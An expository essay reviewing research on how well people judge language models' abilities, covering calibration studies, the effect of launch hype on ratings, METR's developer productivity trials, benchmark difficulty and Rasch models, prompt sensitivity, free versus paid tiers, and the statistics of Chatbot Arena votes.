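*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell whether a chatbot's answer is right. The study used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Newer models have long since overtaken all three, so the results are partly out of date.

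Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from a benchmark that covers subjects from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Most participants did not know the subjects well enough to check the answers, so they had to rely on the explanations.

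The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own internal confidence. Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If it gives C a probability of 46% on a multiple-choice question, and A, B and D each get less, it will answer C with 46% confidence. For the trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Users normally see only the model's explanation, not these probabilities, and the explanation may sound as assured at 46% as at 99%.

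To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands. For each band, they took the difference between the average estimate and the share of right answers, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Clara, who gave 60% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one, would have an error of 0.42, because she was 40 points too low on 80 answers and 50 points too high on 20. Participants' calibration errors were much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated the models' accuracy.

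The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If ties count as half, Anna, who said 80% every time, would score 0.5, and Ben, who sorted the answers into two piles, would score 0.78.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Participants' estimates |
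|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as Ben did, but the participants' ability to do so was much closer to Anna's. Very little of the models' information about which answers to distrust reached the participants.

In further experiments, the researchers varied the confidence expressed in the models' explanations (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and their length (long, short or no explanation). Participants gave lower estimates when the wording expressed uncertainty, but they also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The extra words didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was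 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", a difference small enough to be due to chance.

An explanation can also contradict the answer it accompanies. GPT-3.5 was asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and it correctly chose velocity. Told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who knew no physics could easily have taken this for a thoughtful reservation.

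Steyvers and colleagues then tested a remedy: matching the model's wording to its internal confidence, so that it expresses uncertainty only when its confidence is low. They did this by reanalyzing their existing data, keeping only the estimates for which the wording happened to match. Participants' calibration and discrimination both improved in this subset, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. A warning that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the right one, and participants who overruled a model were right only 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

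The choice of questions may partly explain the overestimation. The researchers chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, which probably meant including more hard ones than a random sample would, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant who assumed from experience that chatbots are usually right would have been too optimistic about this set. Participants' poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is harder to explain this way. But they read a single explanation and could not ask follow-up questions, so they had less information than someone in a real conversation.

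Better models could make users look well calibrated even if the users' judgment hasn't improved. Suppose a user gives every answer a 90% chance of being right. With a model that is right 55% of the time, she is badly overconfident. If the next model is right 92% of the time, her estimate is almost perfect, but she still can't tell which answers are wrong.

### Judging a whole model

People usually hear about a model before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects users' later opinions of the model. They gave each of 162 people one of six models, three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (two small Claude models and Claude Sonnet 4). Each person first saw a page describing a model from the same company, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The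 description was accurate for a third of the participants, oversold the model for another third (for instance, by presenting GPT-3.5 as GPT-5) and undersold it for the rest.

Everyone then did three tasks with the model: recreating a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and turning sets of letters into funny acronyms. The best entry in each task won $10. Before and after the tasks, participants rated the model's usefulness and ease of use and, separately, its intelligence. GPT-5 marked the work against a fixed scheme. For the letters CRTW, a high-scoring entry included "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" and a low-scoring one included "Cat Rabbit Turtle Watermelon."

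Before the tasks, participants with an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those with an undersold one. They probably gave these ratings after seeing the description page, which is the order assumed in the results section. In the paper's account of the procedure, the ratings came first, but a gap this large would then have arisen by chance, which would happen only about once in a thousand such experiments.

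After the tasks, the oversold models had lost ground and the undersold ones had gained, but according to Morabito and colleagues the gap had not closed completely. The description made no measurable difference to the quality of the work, which depended on the model that people were really using. The change in a participant's ratings had almost nothing to do with how good the work was. It depended much more on whether the model had met the participant's expectations and on how confident the participant had come to feel about the tasks. The researchers expressed these links as the change in ratings, in standard deviations, that went with a rise of one standard deviation in each factor:

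| Factor | Usefulness and ease of use | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The title claims more than these figures can support. The ratings moved towards the truth, whereas they would have stayed where the description put them if users had rated only the pitch. Two thirds of the people with oversold models were using the weakest model in the family, and two thirds of those with undersold models were using the strongest, so ratings would be expected to fall in the first group and rise in the second, as they did, if people noticed some of the real difference. But extreme first ratings also tend to drift back towards the average anyway. The paper contains no direct test of whether the final ratings were higher for the better models, or of whether the remaining gap was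 larger than chance would produce. The description clearly mattered, but it's unclear how its influence compares with that of the model's true capability.

The marks for the finished work are also rough. Three people marked a sample of the entries, and their marks agreed only weakly with one another (an average correlation of 0.30) and no better with GPT-5's. Random error in the marks would hide part of any link between quality and impressions. The pictures differed little anyway, because the same image generator drew all of them and the models only wrote its instructions.

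Even so, the experiment suggests that two friends who have used equally capable models may disagree about them because one read an enthusiastic launch post and the other didn't. The participants had worked with the model for at least 15 minutes, longer than many people spend before they form an opinion. Those who used chatbots often were as easily influenced as those who rarely did.

### An older model with better manners

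Judges who don't know which model they are reading can still rate the more capable one lower if they dislike how it talks. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen of the freelancing company Upwork found that GPT-3.5 scored higher than its successor GPT-4o, which beats it on most benchmarks.

Researchers hired professional writers to compose hundreds of everyday conversations, such as a customer cancelling a subscription or a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe. At each point in a conversation, several language models wrote a version of the next turn. Five annotators compared each version with the writer's, without knowing where either came from. They scored how similar the two were in content and style, and whether the model's version was a reasonable thing to say.

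The annotators scored how closely each model's content and style resembled a scriptwriter's. They never compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o directly, so their scores don't quite show a preference for the older model. They also had instructions to mark down wordy replies. A reply that contained everything in the writer's turn but added relevant details could get at most 3 out of 5 for content. Subasic and colleagues looked at 60 turns on which the two models' scores differed and found that GPT-4o tended to be more long-winded and less engaging.

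One published example shows how poorly ratings can reflect usefulness. When a customer was looking for a truck, the scripted assistant recommended a Ford F-150 and suggested a test drive, while the model asked about passengers, fuel, budget and several other things. An annotator gave the model the lowest mark on all three scales. Many truck buyers would prefer the questions, though perhaps not all at once.

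The marks for reasonableness are more revealing because they don't depend on resemblance to the script. They were above 80% for every real model and differed little between them, although the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. In conversations about subjects such as printers and recipes, annotators could hardly tell a 2022 model from a 2025 one by judging only whether replies made sense. The researchers had deliberately left out complex mathematics and programming.

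A model can also be trained to do well on content and style. The researchers further trained Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on some of the writers' conversations. Its marks rose by about 40%, to roughly the level of GPT-5. That training would not have taught it to solve the harder problems that GPT-5 can. All five annotators gave the same mark only about a quarter of the time, so a single reader's impression would be less reliable than the averages.

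### Judging after real work

People who use AI for their own work have better evidence than any of these judges, because they know the subject, can run the code, and find out whether it does what they wanted. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested how well such people judge the help they get. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who varied in how much they had used language models, as the programmer Willison describes. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

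The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the developer remembered it taking about 80. The 19% estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval (a range of plausible values) from 2% to 39%, but even the bottom of that range is a slowdown.

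The developers misjudged time rather than capability in the strict sense. A developer could be right that a model writes good code and still overlook the minutes spent waiting for it, reading its suggestions and fixing them. No one did the same task both with and without the model, so the developers had nothing to compare their time with. Most people who say that a chatbot saves them hours every week also lack that comparison.

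The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks in total. METR (2026) reports that AI now appeared to cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back some tasks for the same reason, so the tasks on which AI helped most were the most likely to be missing. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

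Because the tools got better, the developers' enthusiasm may have become more accurate without any improvement in their judgment. Their enthusiasm also made their judgment harder to check, since a trial needs people willing to work without AI for a while.

Surveys avoid this problem, but their answers can't be checked against a measured result. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast. For questions about the value of their work, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times as much. Part of the difference is probably that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

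METR looked more closely at seven survey respondents who estimated a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but they may have overcorrected.

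## What does a conversation leave out?

Even if a judge marks every answer in a conversation correctly, she still has to guess how the system would answer questions she didn't ask. Her guess may be wrong because her questions were too easy to show the system's limits, because she phrased them badly, or because she was talking to a weaker version than the one she means to judge.

### From one answer to the next

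A business owner who wants a chatbot to answer her clients' emails can't test it on every email. She tries a few, then decides what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such decisions the human generalisation function. It describes how likely a person thinks the model is to get another question right after seeing its answer to one question.

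A better model can leave its user worse off if she generalises wrongly. In an example from the paper, one model answers every arithmetic question correctly but can do nothing else. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who works out that the first model is good only for arithmetic asks it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. When she sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, she naturally assumes that it can do the easier kind too, so she asks it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. She gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps, she would have done better with the weaker model.

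To find out how people generalise, the researchers recruited participants on Prolific. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, on subjects from law to arithmetic. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, because few people see a connection between, for example, knowledge of a television sitcom and arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would lead people to revise their estimates, and showed participants more of those. They collected 18,972 judgments.

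Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. If a model answered a basic question about colour correctly, people were unlikely to trust it more on chemistry, but if it got the question wrong, they were more likely to trust it less. This is a sensible way to judge people, but models' mistakes often follow different patterns. For example, Meta's Llama 2 correctly worked out a footballer's final position after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

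Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's beliefs would match the performance of eight models. Their score, from 0 to 1, is higher when people trust right answers and distrust wrong ones. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, for a user who relies on any answer she thinks is more likely right than wrong, but lowest, at 0.379, for a user who insists on 99% confidence, as she might with medical advice. For the second user, the small and much weaker model Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. The researchers concluded that where mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them.

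This conclusion rests on a very small difference. At the 99% setting, distrust of a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as trust in a right one, so the score almost entirely measures how far people distrust the wrong answers. A score just under 0.4 means people gave a wrong answer roughly a 60% chance of being right, whether it came from GPT-4 or Alpaca. The beliefs were also BERT's predictions of what people would think, for only 500 sampled pairs of questions, and nobody in the experiment used a model. The scores better support a more modest conclusion, that GPT-4's greater ability did not help people see where it would fail.

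### Projecting human difficulty

The calculus user was wrong to assume that what is easier for people is easier for a model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to people and to GPT-3.5. The model got 82% right and the average person 67%, but how hard people found a problem did not predict whether the model would solve it.

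In one experiment, 911 participants predicted the model's performance on particular problems, with a bonus for accuracy. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' estimate of the model's chances fell by about 3 points. In a separate group, who predicted how another person would do, the estimate fell by about 6.5 points. Participants therefore treated human difficulty as about half as relevant to the model as to another person, although it did not predict the model's performance. They also lost more confidence in the model after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

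Feedback corrects this habit only partly. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learnt each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants settled on this policy and 34% gave the AI every problem. When the researchers presented the same AI as an impersonal "black box", 73% settled on the policy and 15% gave the AI every problem.

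The mistake made fairly little difference here, since giving the AI all 20 problems in a set, half of them easy, yields about 13 right answers instead of 14. But the participants had seen 60 marked answers, and few people who judge a chatbot by talking to it ever see any.

Projection can also put people off a good system. Dewey is a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. Most of its answers are very useful, but it sometimes misunderstands the question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about brands of baby food, but the second is a much stranger mistake for a person to make. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current and expectant parents failures of one kind or the other, taken from real conversations. Afterwards, 49% of those who had seen the reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting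 articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen the strange ones. A human adviser who confused car seats with baby food would probably be unreliable about everything else, but Dewey was usually reliable.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, and that they keep expecting this after seeing evidence to the contrary.

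People also project their own preferences onto AI. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 people to make nine economic decisions, such as how many of 100 tokens to bet at given odds or give to a stranger. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. On every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people had chosen than to what the model chose, and individuals tended to predict something close to their own choice. Participants who had used AI more were no more accurate.

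This experiment concerns the model's choices rather than its skill. There is no correct number of tokens to give a stranger, so nobody overrated or underrated the model's ability. But the results do suggest that when people don't know what a model would do, they assume it would do what they would, and that ordinary use doesn't correct this assumption.

### Questions that are too easy

A judge learns most about a system's limits from questions near those limits, and everyday questions are usually far below them. A formula from educational testing shows how much this matters. Georg Rasch published it in 1960 to describe how people do on tests, and researchers now fit it to the benchmark results of language models, as *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes. It puts the ability of a model and the difficulty of a question on the same scale:

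P(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(ability − difficulty)))

If a question's difficulty equals the model's ability, the model has a 50% chance of getting it right. Suppose one model has an ability of 2 and another an ability of 4.

| | Difficulty −2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 2 | 98.2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Ability 4 | 99.8% | 73% | 1.8% |

The first column represents a user who asks only for recipes and polite letters, and both models look perfect there. The stronger model's odds of being right are about 7.4 times the weaker one's in every column, but few people could tell odds of 400 to 1 from odds of 55 to 1 by chatting. The models also look nearly the same in the last column, because the questions there are too hard for either.

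Suppose a judge doesn't know which of the two models she is talking to and thinks them equally likely. If it answers 20 of the easy questions correctly, the probability that it is the stronger model rises only from 50% to 58%. One right answer at difficulty 3 would raise it to 73%. A wrong answer to an easy question would be even stronger evidence, because the weaker model is about seven times as likely to give one, though even that model gives one only about once in 56 questions. This inference also requires the question to be easy for models, not just for people. A judge who assumes that models and people find the same questions easy may draw a strong conclusion from a failure that means very little.

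*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) makes the same point using Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer can pin down a model's ability. Fisher information is highest when the question's difficulty is close to the model's ability. Under the Rasch formula it equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a right answer. For the model with an ability of 4, it is 0.25 at difficulty 4 and about 0.0025 at difficulty −2, so the judge would need about 100 of the easy questions to learn as much as from one well-matched question.

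A few hard requests among many easy ones don't much help a user tell two models apart. If 95% of her requests have difficulty −2 and 5% have difficulty 3, the weaker model gets 94.6% right and the stronger one 98.4%. At 40 requests a week, she can expect about two bad answers from the weaker model and fewer than one from the stronger. She would also have to notice them, and most would be answers to her hardest questions, which she is probably least able to check.

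Professional testers have the same trouble. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a benchmark made up mostly of easy questions can show two models as nearly tied when they differ greatly on hard ones. The paper estimates the difficulty of the questions in 25 popular benchmarks and finds that 10 of them cover the range of difficulty very unevenly. It also proves that if a benchmark has no questions in some range of difficulty, an improvement confined to that range can go undetected, however many times testers repeat the questions. A person's usual requests are like a small benchmark with very large gaps, so years of daily use may not reveal that models have improved.

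Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge and reasoning, and found that many no longer challenged 72 models released after June 2024. A favourite test question that someone has used since 2024 has probably become too easy as well.

Any one benchmark may be too easy or too hard to show a difference between two models. For instance, the reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, although o3 is more capable. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to get round this problem by combining 38 benchmarks of different difficulty, using a formula to place 179 models on one scale.

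Ho and colleagues admit that a single scale is a simplification. Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's tended to do the opposite. A judge who found a hard question that separated two models would therefore learn which was better at that kind of question, but might be wrong to assume the same model was better at other kinds.

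Two models that look equally capable can seem very different to talk to. In July 2026, many developers were comparing OpenAI's Sol with Anthropic's Fable, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026). AI researcher Peter Gostev called Fable a "wise owl" and likened Sol to a rottweiler. Someone who asks only for recipes might notice such a difference in manner at once and mistake it for a difference in ability.

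### Whether any prompt works

The Rasch formula counts every wrong answer against a model's ability, but a model can also fail because of how the user asked. Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous essayist, wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model generate text. A wrong answer shows only that one prompt failed, and another might succeed. Gwern reported that, in experiments with GPT-3, apparent failures nearly always disappeared after a change of prompt or settings.

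Gwern's *GPT 3* gives several examples of the model's performance changing with the prompt. The model did much better at arithmetic when the numbers contained commas, because of the way it split them into tokens. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored below chance in OpenAI's paper but over 70% with better prompts. It translated from French worse when its developers first gave it ten sample translations than when they gave it none, apparently because it treated the samples as a story to continue. Gwern compares such tests to an IQ test on a child who dislikes the examiner, since the child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly do brilliantly by accident.

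The first half of the maxim needs a condition, because a model can succeed by accident. If someone asks a question with four possible answers ten times and the model guesses each time, it will guess correctly at least once 94% of the time. A success proves knowledge only if the model could not easily have guessed the answer and the user did not keep trying until she saw the one she wanted. Even then, one success doesn't show that the model can do the task reliably.

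Failed prompts can't prove that a model lacks an ability, but repeated failures are still evidence that it does. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that a model can or cannot do a task, and then five different prompts fail. If each prompt had an independent 50% chance of bringing out the ability in a model that has it, the probability that this model has it falls to 3%. If the chance was only 10%, the probability falls to 37%. How much she should conclude from the failures therefore depends on how well she prompts, which she may not know. Someone who blames every failure on bad prompting makes the claim that the model has the ability impossible to refute.

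Some users blame their own prompts when a model fails. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot to look up the health effects of an ingredient and plan a day out. Nearly all had a strategy for writing prompts, but the strategies conflicted. Some wrote as much detail as possible, while others kept prompts short because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones. They had learnt mostly by trial and error or from friends and social media, and nobody mentioned Microsoft's guidance. When Copilot didn't find what they wanted, they often blamed their own wording. They may sometimes have been right, but someone who always blames their own wording will overrate a weak system.

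Models have become much easier to instruct since 2020, though not uniformly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants. He considers it very useful to people who know how to set up a task for it, though most of the feedback he had seen was negative. Someone with a low opinion of Astra may therefore just be worse at instructing it than someone with a high opinion.

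### Settings and versions

Developers and users also make choices outside the prompt that change how a model performs. For example, telling GPT-4.5 to play a young introvert roughly doubled its success at seeming human. Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much work they do before answering. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis at its maximum setting, but Zvi notes that at a lower setting it ties with its rivals at 62 points. So which model is best depends on how long the user will wait and how much she will pay.

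Tools make an even larger difference. A model in a chat window can only describe how to reorganise a program, but the same model with access to the files can make the changes, run the program and fix what breaks. *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing* (Eadicicco, February 2026) reported that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that carries out tasks for the user, was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month.

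A product's name can also hide which model is answering. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of the service. Its self-reported knowledge cutoff was April 2024. He thought many people would assume the voice model was the smartest, because it feels as if an AI you can talk to should be. Anyone who judged OpenAI's models by speaking to ChatGPT was therefore judging technology about two years old.

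Free users often get a weaker model too. In June 2026, ChatGPT let them send ten messages in five hours before moving them to a weaker version, according to KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). A notice told them that their time had run out, but anyone who judged ChatGPT on fifteen messages in that period would still have been judging two models. Smartmania's *ChatGPT, Gemini, nebo Claude?* describes a different arrangement, in which free users could chat without limit but only with GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, while subscribers could use the stronger Sol. Google, by contrast, gave free users some access to its Pro model.

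Most people have seen only the free versions of AI products. Axios reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week and just over 50 million, or about one in 18, pay for it. Some others have paid access through an employer or university.

Several experts believe that judging AI from conversation alone leads people to underrate it. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, wrote in April 2026 that many people had settled their view of AI after one session with free ChatGPT. In a passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy adds that the voice mode will fumble "the dumbest questions" while OpenAI's best paid model spends an hour competently restructuring an entire code base. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Eadicicco that the free version is like an eager but inexperienced intern and the paid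 version is like a seasoned one.

These are informed opinions rather than measurements. To test them, someone would have to ask free and paying users what the best current models can do, then compare their answers with the models' results. Even a large gap between the two groups would be hard to interpret, because people who find AI useful are more likely to pay for it. Paying users can also overestimate AI, as the developers in METR's study did when they thought it had saved them time.

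People may also use AI lightly because they have little need for it, rather than because they have failed to see what it can do. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison quoted in February 2026, thinks talk of a "capability gap" between models and their users lets OpenAI avoid admitting that many people have little need for its product. If Evans is right, a person who tried free ChatGPT and could think of nothing to do with it on an average day may have judged it accurately for her own purposes. She would be wrong only if she concluded that a programmer with a paid agent had no use for it either.

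## Can people tell which of two models is better?

Many people voting together can usually tell which of two models gives better answers, but one person with a handful of chats can reliably detect only a large difference, even when comparing both answers directly. Most of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, according to Contrary Research, as a side project by Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, then doctoral students at Berkeley. They wanted a test that reflected how people use language models, which fixed academic benchmarks did less and less.

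Each vote on the website follows the same steps:

1. A visitor types a prompt on any subject.
2. The website picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled only A and B.
3. The visitor continues the conversation if she wants to.
4. She presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad.
5. The website reveals the models' names.

Participants in Morabito and colleagues' experiment based their ratings of a model partly on the description they had read of it. Arena voters see no description, although some may recognise a model by its style. Nobody checks whether their votes are correct. A voter who asks when a treaty was signed may choose the answer with the wrong date because it reads better, and her vote counts as much as that of someone who knows the date.

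### From votes to ratings

The share of votes that a model wins is a poor basis for a ranking, because a model can win often by meeting weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, allows for this by giving each model a rating *R* and assuming that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ)/400))

This is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of a question, on a scale borrowed from chess. If A leads B by 400 points, A's odds of winning are ten to one. A computer adjusts all the ratings together until each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change the predictions.

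The formula can compare models that were never matched directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76% of the time. This prediction assumes that a model's strength is a single number. If A writes better code and B writes better poems, the winner depends on what visitors ask for, and different visitors could reverse the ranking.

The ratings also don't measure whether either model is good. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, calculated their own ratings from Arena votes and counted "both are bad" as half a win for each model, the same as a tie. Two bad models would therefore have the same gap in ratings as two excellent ones if voters split between them in the same proportions.

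### How many comparisons it takes

Small leads take a surprising number of votes to detect. Suppose testers accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference between two equally good models, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the stronger model wins a share 1/2 + *d* of the decisive votes (those for one answer or the other), the testers need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² / (4*d*²)

decisive votes. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. For a 90% chance of detection, 1.28 replaces 0.84. The last column of the table shows how often the stronger model would win most of nine decisive comparisons, about as many as a curious user might try in an evening.

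| Lead in points | Stronger model wins | Votes for an 80% chance | Votes for a 90% chance | Stronger model wins most of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 100 | 130 | 81% |
| 50 | 57% | 380 | 510 | 67% |
| 20 | 53% | 2,400 | 3,200 | 57% |

Halving a small lead roughly quadruples the number of decisive votes needed to detect it. Only about 64% of the votes in Chen and colleagues' data were decisive, so detecting a 20-point lead would take around 3,700 votes in total.

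A user who picks whichever model wins most of her nine comparisons will do better than chance, but not by much unless the lead is large. The testers' 5% standard requires one model to win at least eight of the nine, which a model with a 100-point lead does only 11% of the time. A friend who tried the same two models on nine other requests could easily reach the opposite conclusion, even if neither of them judged badly.

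Differences that a user cannot detect may not matter to her. If she would prefer one model's answers 53% of the time, she loses little by choosing the other for requests of that kind. If she prefers one model's answers nine times out of ten in her own work, she would notice after about a dozen comparisons, even if the public is evenly split. But everyday requests may be too easy to reveal a large difference between two models on hard ones.

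Adding more people is better than collecting more comparisons from the same person if the aim is to find out what people in general prefer. A user who likes short answers will keep favouring the terser model, so her votes are correlated. If the correlation between votes by the same person is 0.1, her votes can never give more information about general preferences than ten independent votes, however many she casts.

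*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examined 34 pairs of Arena models that had at least 200 decisive votes each. In the median pair, the stronger model won 82% of the time, so 26 votes would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But in six pairs, the stronger model won no more than 60% of the time, and a typical pair that close would need about 500 votes. Lee concludes that when a comparison finds no clear winner, the testers have often collected too few votes, so they should not assume that the models are equal.

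Lee recommends starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate how many more are necessary. In one worked example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies a full test of 731 votes. This approach works for spotting large differences, but such a small pilot provides little information about a close contest. With 50 votes, a 56% result is compatible with a true win rate from about 42% to 70%. The full test might therefore need fewer than 100 votes or many thousands, and the model that won the pilot could be the one people like less.

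Testers may need fewer votes if they avoid prompts on which the models are nearly tied, because the information from each vote is roughly proportional to *d*². Lee proves that if the difference is spread thinly over all kinds of prompts, no scheme does substantially better than using each kind as often as it normally occurs. If the difference is concentrated in a few kinds, testers can first try some prompts of every kind and then use the remaining votes where the models differ. On real Arena votes, this two-stage method brought no benefit on average. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts with human verdicts, it raised the average chance of detection only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

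The figures in Lee's paper don't support its further claim that MT-Bench, with its fixed prompts, separates models more clearly than the Arena because preferences vary less from prompt to prompt. In the median pair, the stronger model won about 79% of the time on MT-Bench, slightly less than on the Arena, and the closest contests were also closer on MT-Bench. These differences may be due to chance, since there were only 15 pairs in one group and 34 in the other.

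People still have trouble telling which of two models is better when they can test the answers. On BigCodeArena, where voters can run the code that the models write, the stronger model won 60% or less of the decisive votes in 41% of the comparisons Lee examined.

### The same models, harsher verdicts

Arena voters became steadily harder to satisfy but kept choosing between models in much the same way. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which neither model had changed. They included only versions that developers had published as fixed, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314, and models whose weights (the numbers inside the model) anyone could download.

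For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average over the whole period was 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-2023 and 2024. Overall, it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Between January and August 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share was less steady in the second half of 2023, when it fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level before partly recovering. This drop may mean little, because few people voted in those months and the website had few models, but the evidence that judgments of which model is better are stable covers less than a year.

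A rise in "both are bad" votes could have causes other than fussier voters. People might have asked harder questions, companies might have run the "fixed" models differently, or the website's design might have led voters to click that button more often. Sceptics might also have replaced early enthusiasts among the voters. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in ways that should have shrunk or removed the rise if one of these explained it.

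| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in points |
|---|---|
| All pairs of unchanged models | 1.71 |
| Allowing for the prompt's language, type and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy, single-question English prompts only | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models with downloadable weights only | 2.12 |
| Within the periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
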